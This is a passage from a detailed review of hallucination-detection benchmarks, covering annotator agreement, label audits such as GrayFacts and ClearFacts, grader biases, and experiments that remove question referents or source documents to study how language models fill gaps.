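Annotators can agree closely because a dataset contains few hard cases. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, reports kappa values between 0.82 and 1.00 for different types of hallucination. The two researchers who labelled the claims used a criterion that made claims easy to cross-check and so filtered out ambiguous or subjective ones. That is reasonable for a test of clear errors, but their agreement doesn't show how consistently annotators would label inferences like "their son", which such a filter would tend to remove.

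Agreement is often lower in datasets that keep hard cases. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled answers as supported by a document or unfaithful to it, and kappa was 0.46 on the answers that three people labelled independently. To find likely hallucinations, the researchers had chosen the answers that shared the fewest words with a human-written answer. This probably also brought in correct answers with unusual wording, which are harder to judge. A low kappa in such a dataset doesn't mean its labels are worse than those of *LongNovel*, because its annotators had harder cases to judge.

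Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong by the benchmark's own definition. Under most definitions, a summary is unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined whether annotators who give a single verdict on a whole summary follow this rule. They had five language models judge each sentence separately in four existing benchmarks. In two of the benchmarks, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five. Annotators seem to often pass a summary when most of it is supported.

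Two annotators who depart from the definition of hallucination in the same way will still agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a detector's agreement with human labels measures how closely it follows human behaviour, not how well it follows the definition. If an annotator passes a whole summary that contains the inference "their son", nobody can tell from the label whether they considered it reasonable or didn't notice it.

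Labels can also be wrong despite a careful procedure. Ding and colleagues required annotators to pass a quiz, had a second annotator review each label, and used five language models to look for possible mistakes in the sentences not marked Ambiguous or Out-Dependent. They still thank a reader who later corrected dozens of errors. Because the second annotator reviewed existing labels, the process also doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label.

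Annotators who review earlier labels may overrule them for good or bad reasons. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined summaries whose original labels combined the votes of three experts. When two language models agreed with each other but not with the experts, the new adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The adjudicators agreed with each other on 83% to 88% of the disputed summaries they reviewed. But they had read the models' explanations and the experts had not, so some of that agreement may come from having read the same arguments.

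## Audits of benchmark labels and automated graders

The study by Atasoy and colleagues is a label audit, in which researchers recheck the labels of a finished benchmark. Rereading every item is slow, so auditors often use language models to flag suspicious labels and have people read only those. This makes large audits practical, but it also affects what the auditors find.

### How Seo and colleagues audited 14 datasets

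*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws on 14 public datasets, including RAGTruth, that researchers use to test automated graders. Each item has a document, a statement and a label for whether the statement is "attributable" to the document.

Seo and colleagues first had a language model read each statement without its document and judge whether anyone could check it as it stood. They dropped the statements that failed, about 42% of the total. One was "This is not considered overpopulation." Another, from RAGTruth, gave "it" a rating of 4.0 stars based on three reviews. A reader with the document may know what "it" is, so the filter removed many statements that are clear in context along with the vague ones. In a separate trial with 100 statements from each dataset, the filter rejected 85 of those from RAGTruth. "Johnny is their son" would probably fail too, because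 the sentence doesn't identify the parents.

After filtering out statements copied from the document, Seo and colleagues were left with 1,749 items, split evenly between the two labels. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then graded every item and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the items, at least one model's verdict contradicted the label. A fifth model checked whether the explanations for these disagreements were complete, coherent and sound, which left 344 items for people to read.

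Two of the paper's authors read each of these items and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If neither found anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong when both judged the reasoning correct, and counted the item as the model's error when both judged it incorrect. They treated all other items as ambiguous. They agreed on only 52.4% of items at first, so they went back over many of the disagreements to correct slips.

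Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the original datasets, since they had filtered and rebalanced the data and had not read every item. Nobody reread the other 1,405 items, so the audit would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

Most of the changes affected statements that the original annotators had rejected. In the cleaned set, the number labelled "not attributable" fell from 873 to 693, while the number labelled "attributable" rose by about 20. The annotators may often have rejected reasonable inferences. But the models were prompted to accept anything the document "strongly implied". If that made the models more lenient than the annotators, they would have disagreed mostly with rejections, and the auditors would have seen few wrongly accepted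 statements.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues put the 159 ambiguous items in a set called GrayFacts and sorted them by the main source of doubt, but 2.5% of the items fit none of their categories.

| Type | Share | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a photographer called Richardson | Names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offence | The company apologised |
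| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average weight is 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

One item can belong to several types. In an example about a football report, the label depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same team. A model accepted the statement because both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't follow English football might reject it. Seo and colleagues classified this item as knowledge but noted that it is also contextual, because several English clubs have "United" in their names and a reader has to work out which one the report means.

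Some of these examples are more debatable than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether "no offence was meant" amounts to an apology, but few would object to "around 198" for 197.9.

The 68 model errors also vary in kind. In one, o3-mini misread a document that calls a lion "the hunter", taking the phrase to mean the photographer who was creeping up on the lion. In another, o3-mini accepted the statement that a council had "unanimously" approved a plan, because the transcript included "motion carries" and the model found no dissent. The auditors called this an over-generalisation. They may be right, but the model's reasoning is closer to a weak contextual inference than to a misreading, and the audit counts both cases as clear mistakes.

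### How cleaning the labels changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items to make a cleaned set, ClearFacts. They then compared graders on the sample before and after cleaning, leaving out the four models that had helped find the problems. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The table shows the top six of nine graders.

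| Grader | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically for this task. It seemed slightly better than o1, a much larger general model, on the original labels, but it was clearly worse on the cleaned ones. A developer relying on the original labels could have picked the wrong model. But the order at the very top and bottom didn't change, and MiniCheck still beat o1 by 86.7 to 85.4 on the items from 11 of the 14 datasets. It fell behind on two of the others, which require several steps of reasoning.

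Some of the general rise in scores comes from how the labels are audited. Atasoy and colleagues audited labels using two models, then measured the same models' accuracy again. If both models called a summary hallucinated and the label called it consistent, overturning the label raised both models' accuracy, and upholding it changed neither. A model could lose accuracy only on a summary where the two models disagreed. The adjudicators never looked at the 83% to 85% of summaries on which the label and both models agreed, so they could not find mistakes that all three shared. After the audit, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on one dataset rose by 4.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 8.5.

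Seo and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by leaving out the four models used for selection. But o1 comes from the same company as two of those models and may share their tendencies. If so, its answers would tend to match their successful challenges, and it would gain from the corrections partly because of this similarity and partly because of its ability.

### Why the scores on the ambiguous set are so low

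Seo and colleagues tested the same graders on GrayFacts, using the original labels. All scored below the score expected from tossing a coin, which is about 40. MiniCheck came first with 30.9, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 26.7. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, and o1 scored 9.4.

A score far below chance is a sign of how the test items were selected. Suppose that 100 statements are so evenly balanced that their labels are effectively random. A grader matches about 50 of the labels. If an auditor keeps only the items where the grader and the label disagree, that grader scores zero on them. A second grader that gives the same verdict as the first on 80% of these items matches only 20% of the labels, while an unrelated grader matches about half. The second grader is no worse than the unrelated one and scores lower only because it resembles the grader used to select the items.

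The selection in GrayFacts was milder, because only one of four models had to contradict an item's label. But for every item, another model had also approved the dissenting model's reasoning, so similar models were bound to do badly against those labels. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the datasets' conventions for ambiguous cases differ slightly, which may also be true.

The scores also depend on how strict a grader is. Across the types of ambiguity, o1 accepted about 86% of the statements. At that rate, it could score as low as 9.4 only if at least three quarters of the original labels were rejections. A program that rejected every statement would therefore have scored at least 43, higher than any of the graders. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each accepted about 56% of the statements, which helps to explain why they scored highest.

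MiniCheck's strictness may come from its training. Its developers trained it on machine-made examples and ANLI, a collection of human-written entailment tests, but not on the 14 datasets. When Seo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ANLI alone, the share of GrayFacts statements it accepted fell from nearly 90% to about two thirds. Training can thus give a grader a convention about how much inference to allow, and the grader can then score higher on other datasets that share the convention, even if the convention is wrong.

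Changing the prompt had a similar effect. With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1 accepted only about 60% of the ambiguous statements. Seo and colleagues credit such examples with making graders more accurate on ClearFacts. But the new prompt also had a stricter rule, which told the model to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the rule.

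o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. This is better evidence that the GrayFacts items are hard, because the comparison doesn't use the labels. Some of the drop is also due to selection, since the auditors had looked for items that models disputed, but they didn't use either of these two models in that search.

### How graders treat additions that are true

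In the "Red Devils" case, a grader used its own knowledge to fill a gap in the document. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They took correct news summaries and inserted short descriptions of people, places or organisations. The articles did not contain these descriptions, some of which were true, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after Belfast, and some false, such as "a city in America". Their benchmark, FHSumBench, has 1,336 summaries, about a third of them with no insertion. A grader must judge separately whether each summary is faithful to the article and whether it is factual.

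The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the right pair of verdicts.

| Summary | Plain prompt | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| True addition | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| False addition | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| No addition | 50.6% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o nearly always caught false additions, but it usually failed to label true ones as unfaithful yet factual. Qi and colleagues read 30 of its errors on true additions from the step-by-step test. In 63% of them, GPT-4o found no hallucination, either because it relied on prior knowledge or because it attributed the addition to the article. In another 30%, it labelled a true addition false.

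With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o passed more clean summaries and more summaries with true additions, but it doesn't seem to have become better at telling the two apart. The first change counts as an improvement and the second as a failure, though a reader who doesn't mind a summary adding that Belfast is in the United Kingdom would welcome both.

These additions are artificial and test background knowledge rather than inference. An article about a Belfast court case need not indicate which country Belfast is in, whereas "their son" depends on evidence in the chat. Still, FHSumBench shows that a grader can approve a statement without finding support for it in the source, so a pass is weak evidence that a model inferred the statement from the text.

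Other graders make the opposite mistake. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the answer key or contained a false claim. A second annotator labelled a third of the answers, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.81). Seven language models then graded the same answers twice, first prompted to judge whether the answer key supported them and then whether they were factually correct.

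With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had accepted. Its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 across the three small models. The second prompt raised this range to 0.62–0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed, going from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. Answer keys are short, so a correct answer often adds something they don't mention. The first prompt was unclear about whether to allow such additions. GPT-5.4 apparently interpreted it as forbidding them, while Claude mostly did not.

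Valjakka and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the extra details from answers. The share of acceptable answers that a grader wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also varied the length and structure of the prompts for GPT-5-mini and found that only the change of criterion mattered. A benchmark that checks whether a one-line key supports an answer may therefore be counting correct elaborations as errors, even if its builders meant to count false claims. Flagging these answers is a mistake only if the benchmark aims to measure factuality, so Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to benchmarks with that aim.

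### Audits with different standards

An audit can also find that the original annotators were too lenient. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, counting only the retrieved documents as evidence. They found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. They also describe an earlier project, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 responses and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

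Yu and colleagues conclude that common benchmarks substantially understate hallucination, which follows if one accepts their rule. Seo and colleagues overturned mostly rejections, while Yu and colleagues added new ones. The two audits don't contradict each other, because their standards and methods of choosing items differed.

Audit results also depend on whether auditors start from a grader's flags or from a model's wrong answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 passages that an automated grader had flagged in answers about heart disease. They confirmed 284 (47%) as hallucinations and attributed 235 (39%) to grader errors. The other 87 were deviations between sources or mismatches between versions. A version mismatch resembles the Giants question if the answer is right for one edition of a guideline but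 the grader checks it against another. The experts reviewed only flagged passages, so the audit can't show how many hallucinations the grader missed.

By contrast, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a check of 500 confident wrong answers to short factual questions. Two annotators confirmed 493 (98.6%) as real errors. The other seven involved an unlisted nickname, a doubtful level of geographical detail or a fault in extracting the answer. Labels can thus be very reliable when a question has one short answer. But the annotators saw the official answer and its accepted variants, so they were mainly checking whether the response matched. They might not have noticed if a question had a second reasonable reading.

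### What a benchmark should provide

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* lists seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have. It should contain errors that models made naturally, test labels that people have verified, long documents, both contradictions and unsupported additions, output from several models, and several subject areas. It should also include training labels with realistic mistakes. None of the 23 existing benchmarks compared in the paper has all seven. TRIVIA+, the benchmark introduced in the paper, has all of them, as expected given that its creators also chose the properties.

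Deliberate errors are apparently much easier to spot than natural ones, which is a strong reason to use natural errors in benchmarks. HaluEval prompted a model to write wrong answers, and a detector trained on that benchmark reached an F1 score of 99.6% on it. The same method reached about 67% on RAGTruth and 66% on TRIVIA+. The ease of spotting deliberate errors may partly explain why GPT-4o did so well on the false additions in FHSumBench.

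Many developers train detectors on cheap labels that contain errors. These errors are not random, because annotators and models make mistakes mostly on hard items. TRIVIA+ therefore takes the unusual step of including extra sets of flawed labels. A language model produced one set, others use the votes of annotators whom the majority overruled, and another flips labels at random. Developers can train on these sets and then test on the clean labels to measure how much the errors reduce detector performance.

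Flawed labels can also distort benchmark scores. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a language model judge given a few worked examples scored 0.69 against the clean labels, while the same verdicts scored 0.93 against the language model's labels. The labeller and the judge used the same basic prompt, so they presumably made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as correct. With randomly flipped labels, the score fell to 0.61. Machine-made labels can therefore bring a similar model's score close to perfect, whereas selecting disputed items, as in GrayFacts, makes its score very low.

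None of the seven properties requires a record of whether an unsupported addition was a reasonable inference, though the instructions for TRIVIA+ annotators do cover such inferences. If an article reports that a company will "pick, pack, ship" products, an answer may state that the company handles fulfilment logistics. Annotators could look up general terms but not facts about particular people, dates or events, so they had to reject an answer that correctly gave Pete Docter's job at Pixar, because the article mentioned only his name. The final labels don't distinguish that correct addition from an invented job title.

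### From a corrected label to a cause

Even a correct label doesn't show how a model came to write a statement. Seo and colleagues read explanations from the models that graded the statements, not from whoever or whatever wrote them. If a language model wrote the summary of the council meeting, it may have written "unanimously" because the transcript recorded no opposition, or because the word is common in reports of council votes, and the statement and its label would be the same either way. A researcher could add a dissenting vote to the transcript and ask for a new summary. If "unanimously" disappeared, the model was probably using the evidence, and if it stayed, the model had either overlooked the vote or written a stock phrase.

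## Experiments that remove or restore missing information

Adding a dissenting vote to the council transcript would be a small controlled experiment. Only the vote changes, so it must be the cause of any consistent difference in the new summaries. Researchers have run larger experiments of this kind on questions and documents, removing information that a model needs or restoring missing information, then comparing the answers.

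Removing or restoring the missing information is the strongest test available because underspecified questions also differ from clear ones in other ways. They may be about more obscure topics or have worse answer keys, and either difference could explain why a model scores 40% on a benchmark's vague questions and 60% on its clear ones. But if every vague question has a clear version with the same answer key, answering both requires the same fact, so the fact's obscurity can't explain a difference in scores.

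### Questions with the subject removed

Sadi and colleagues built such pairs from 142 questions in existing tests. They paired each original question with a version that leaves out its referent, the person or thing it is about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both versions have the same answer key. In May 2026 they gave every version to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone scored a response.

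| | Original question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on about a third of the reduced questions. When they did answer, they were wrong more often than when they answered the original questions. But the share of all questions answered wrongly fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models attempted fewer answers. Whether removing the referent "increased hallucination" therefore depends on whether one counts errors per question or per attempted answer.

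The most convincing results come from the 469 cases in which a model attempted both versions of a question. In 97 of them it was right on the original and wrong on the reduced version, and in only 20 was it wrong on the original and right on the reduced version. Those 20 are probably due to luck or sensitivity to wording, since a model shouldn't do better with less information. If 20 of the 97 were equally accidental, 77 cases remain, or about 16% of the pairs, in which the missing referent seems to have caused the wrong answer.

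The effect varied between models. Gemma 3's error rate on attempted answers rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. Fourteen questions were already faulty because they referred to multiple-choice options that the prompt didn't include. Without them, the overall error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, so they don't explain the result. The registered main comparison found a difference of 38.2 points between clear general-knowledge questions and underspecified specialist ones, but it is less useful than the paired comparison because the questions differed in both subject matter and how fully they were specified.

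### Whether the wording shows that an answer is a guess

A model that fills a gap can at least tell the user what it assumed. Models stated an assumed referent or mentioned missing information in only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to reduced questions (5.7%). Sadi and colleagues found these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed a few.

Hedging words such as "I think" or "might" were hardly more helpful. Models hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers. The rate was 27.3% for reduced questions and 22.3% for the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. Models hedged more when they were wrong than when they were right, but the signal was weak. If a user took one wrong answer and one right answer at random and picked the more hedged one as wrong, tossing a coin for ties, they would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing at random.

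It is harder to generalise about how often models ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models answered directly in more than 95% of cases under most conditions. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying retrieved passages lowered the rate further. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), by contrast, models played a game in which they followed building instructions that sometimes left out a detail. In a pilot version with no penalty for questions, the models asked one on almost every underspecified turn, so the researchers began deducting five points per question.

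The type of gap probably matters as much as the downside of asking. "This chief" obviously refers to someone the prompt hasn't identified, but "the Giants" looks like a complete name, and a model can answer without noticing that there are two teams. A rate of one in three for the first type is weak evidence about the second. Training also affects how often models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including underspecified questions, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

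### How two raters agreed on the wrong label

Two authors scored the responses. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual responses that both scored (kappa 0.853), which most researchers would consider very good. But the scoring rules counted a reply that only asks for clarification as an abstention, and the raters had marked many such replies incorrect. Both made this mistake on all 19 of the clarification requests they had both scored.

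Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues used an AI assistant to help review all 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language. They relabelled 247 as abstentions, of which 238 were replies to reduced questions. The rest kept their labels because they also offered an answer. The published totals imply that the raters had classed no requests for clarification as abstentions.

Without the correction, the main result would have been different. After the correction, 245 answers to reduced questions were wrong. If the raters had marked all 238 relabelled replies as wrong, the error rate would have been 483 out of 709, or 68%, instead of 52%. The true uncorrected rate is a little lower because the raters had marked a few of these replies as correct. The best available response to an unanswerable question would have looked like the main sign of hallucination, and the high agreement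 between raters would have made that conclusion seem reliable.

The raters could also tell from the wording which version of a question they were scoring. This is hard to avoid in an experiment on wording, but their expectations could have affected how they scored doubtful cases.

### A worked estimate of *q*

The results allow a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a model settles on the reading the answer key assumes. Dividing accuracy on the underspecified questions by accuracy on their fully specified twins gives *q* if the assumptions behind the formula hold. Among attempted answers, the models were right on 48.0% of the reduced questions and 60.9% of the originals, so

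*q* ≈ 48.0 / 60.9 ≈ 0.79.

On this estimate, a model that read the question correctly and attempted an answer would have chosen the intended referent about four times in five. Estimates for the five models range from 0.69 for Gemma 3 to 0.95 for Nemotron.

But the two percentages come from different sets of questions. The models attempted 98.3% of the originals but only 66.3% of the reduced versions, presumably skipping those with the fewest clues. Comparing only the 469 cases where a model attempted both versions removes part of the problem. For those cases, the published counts imply about 225 correct answers to the reduced versions and 302 to the originals, which gives a *q* of about 0.75. This is lower than 0.79 because the models did somewhat better than average on the originals whose reduced versions they also attempted.

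The figure of 0.75 covers only the questions that the models answered. If every request for clarification counted as a failure to find the right referent, *q* would be 31.8 / 59.9, or 0.53. That count is too harsh, because a model that asks for clarification hasn't chosen a reading. No calculation can show what the models would have answered if they hadn't asked.

The value of *q* is also oddly high. The Giants question has two readings, but "this chief" could be any of thousands of people, so a model that guessed blindly would almost never be right. Sadi and colleagues note that some reduced questions still constrain the answer so strongly that a model could work it out without knowing the referent. Some models may also have recognised well-known test questions from their training data. In either case, the ratio measures something other than a sensible choice between two teams, and the estimate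 is best read as an illustration of the method.

### Questions rewritten to include what was missing

The opposite experiment starts with questions that are already vague and adds the missing information. Huang and colleagues took 3,824 questions from four widely used benchmarks and used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify each as fully specified or underspecified. The model labelled 15.9% of questions as underspecified in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research.

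GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the questions labelled underspecified than on the others in all four benchmarks. That comparison alone has the weakness described above, because the two groups contain different questions. Huang and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the underspecified questions and the other model answer the rewritten versions. The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting, as scored by a language model judge.

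| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% → 73.4% | 54.9% → 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% → 61.3% | 45.3% → 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% → 92.8% | 84.3% → 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% → 51.5% | 42.0% → 54.6% |

Every score improved. A second measure, based on the words an answer shares with the key, gave similar results, except that Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell by 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions rather than the models' limitations.

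The classifier is a weak point, with an accuracy of 71% on one set of labelled questions and 77% on a smaller set checked by an expert, or 74% on average. If it mislabelled 26% of clear questions and the same share of vague ones, it would label 26% of a perfectly clear benchmark as underspecified, which is more than it labelled in TriviaQA. Its error rate must therefore vary between benchmarks, and the range of 16% to 53% is only a rough guide. Some of its explanations are plainly wrong, such as the claim that February was the second month of a Roman year that began with March.

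A more serious problem is that the rewriting model was given the answer key. It was told to keep the core intent of the question and to make the given answer indisputable. These instructions conflicted when the key was doubtful, and the published examples suggest that the model often favored the key over the question's original intent.

The question in the paper's title is one of these. "Who is the richest club in the championship?" comes from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches, and its answer key lists Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which the benchmark marked wrong. But in English football, the Championship is the division below the Premier League. Leicester played there in the 2023–24 season, while Manchester City plays in the Premier League, so GPT-4o's answer was at least defensible. The rewritten question asks which club "in the English Premier League"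 had the highest revenue according to the most recent financial reports. GPT-4o answered Manchester City and was marked correct.

The person who typed the search may have meant the Premier League, in which case the rewrite restored hidden context. But the rewriting model's only evidence for this was the answer key. It may instead have changed a clear reference to one league into a reference to another to make the recorded answer correct.

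In other, clearer examples, the higher score comes from replacing a question that didn't fit its key. One HotpotQA question asks for the code name of the landing barge that provided hot meals to a landing crew. Its key is "Operation Neptune", which was the naval part of the Normandy landings, not a barge. The rewritten question asks for the code name of the landings' naval assault phase. A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", and the key credits Felix Mendelssohn. Those are two different pieces, and Gemini had answered Richard Wagner, who wrote the second. The rewritten question mentions only Mendelssohn's piece.

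Rewriting a question could also make it easier. One FRAMES question asks who was king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history. The rewrite identifies the attack as the Bath School bombing of May 18, 1927, so the model only has to work out who was king then. Dividing GPT-4o's two FRAMES scores would give a *q* of 0.53, but much of the gap between the scores may come from research that the rewriter did for the model. Huang and colleagues found little word overlap between the rewrites and the answers, but checking for overlap can't detect this kind of help, since "Bath School" shares no words with "King Prajadhipok".

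Huang and colleagues describe the rewriting experiment as an upper bound on what clearer questions could achieve, which seems right. Its questions are vague in the ways that real questions are, but some of their answer keys are bad. The reduced questions used by Sadi and colleagues have answer keys that fit a clear original, but hardly anyone would ask the reduced versions.

### Tasks with a document removed

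Information can also be missing from the material a model is given. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, tested this as part of FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 prompts for what they call intent hallucination. They use the term for responses that leave out part of a request or address something that isn't in it, even if every fact in the response is true. In one group of tasks, the model needs three texts but receives only two. For example, a prompt asks how Article 1 contradicts Article 2 but supports Article 3, without including Article 1. A good response points out that the article is missing and either asks for it or declines to answer.

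The models rarely did this well. The table shows the share of responses that received a perfect score from the automatic grader.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a response to a question about an article | 9% | 29% | 23% |
| Explain how three articles relate | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarise and compare three articles | 6% | 9% | 11% |

These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The models' behaviour when they didn't ask for the missing input is more informative. When one of the inputs for the first task was missing, models often changed the task and assessed how well the response summarised the article, although the prompt had asked how well it answered a question. In the second task, some models invented the missing article and wrote about it as if it were real. Others told the user that they were assuming a hypothetical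 article and then continued.

A model that invents a missing article without comment may have misread the prompt as including one. If the model calls the article hypothetical, it has clearly detected that the article was missing and made one up anyway, and the user knows what to disregard. Hao and colleagues describe both as ways of inventing missing content and don't report how often each occurred.

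The experiment has no control condition in which the same models get all three texts, so some of the low scores may come from long and complicated prompts. The grader is also less well tested here. Hao and colleagues found that it agreed closely with human scores on 1,000 responses, but all of those came from the other half of the benchmark, where nothing is missing from the prompt. Surprisingly, Mistral 7B, the weakest model in that half, did best on two of the three tasks in the table. It may have declined more often for reasons unrelated to noticing that a text was missing.

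### What one added instruction can change

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study, gives a better idea of whether models can notice such gaps. It asked three-part questions and supplied reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. A judge model scored each part separately. The test had 30 cases on immigration, studying abroad and software, and each model answered every case five times.

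With a prompt that only introduced the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude did not.

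The questions and documents were the same in both conditions, so the models could evidently find the gaps. Their earlier answers mostly came from trying to help with general knowledge, which the first prompt did not rule out. A benchmark that used only the first prompt would record a very high hallucination rate for a model that almost never hallucinates when one more sentence is added to the prompt.

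The scoring doesn't separate good inferences from bad ones, either, and an added claim counts against a model even if it is true. Mohammadi deliberately included cases with tempting conclusions. In one, the material explains that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model that concludes the family's healthcare is then free, as a reader might well do, gets the same label as one that makes up a fee.

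With the instruction in place, the remaining failures were subtler. Models overstated the material, for instance by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". These failures were hard to grade. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. The experiment's result is therefore clear for filled gaps but uncertain for small exaggerations. Because there were only 30 cases, all written by one person, even the clear result needs repeating on a larger scale.

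### When the documents don't contain enough to answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed labeling a context sufficient for a question if it contains the information needed for a definitive answer. Graders can decide this without an answer key or a model's response, so the label doesn't depend on whether the model was right.

In their examples, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. This seems strict, as most readers would assume France. They accept a contextual inference if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The text is then sufficient because he almost certainly lives in France. For an ambiguous question, a context is sufficient if it answers each reading and shows which answer belongs to which reading. If the question is about the Giants'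 playoff record, passages covering both Giants teams would be sufficient, and a model could then give both answers with labels.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used the model to sort questions from three benchmarks by whether the accompanying passages were sufficient. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions sampled from Musique, even though that benchmark supplies the passages.

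Models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient, but the leading ones also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from training, but they found other explanations in individual cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the passages supplied one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest. Sometimes the model guessed the right interpretation of an ambiguous question. A benchmark would reject all of these correct answers if it treated every answer from insufficient context as a hallucination, and would accept them all, including lucky guesses, if it checked only the final answer.

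Supplying documents also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Each model was given the same questions in both conditions, so the change comes from the documents. But adding documents changes many things at once, and models should abstain less when the documents contain the answer.

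In later tests, smaller models also often failed to abstain. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) found that models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some also made the opposite error, refusing to answer up to 29.7% of the questions whose passages contained the answer.

### Replacing an answer with its category

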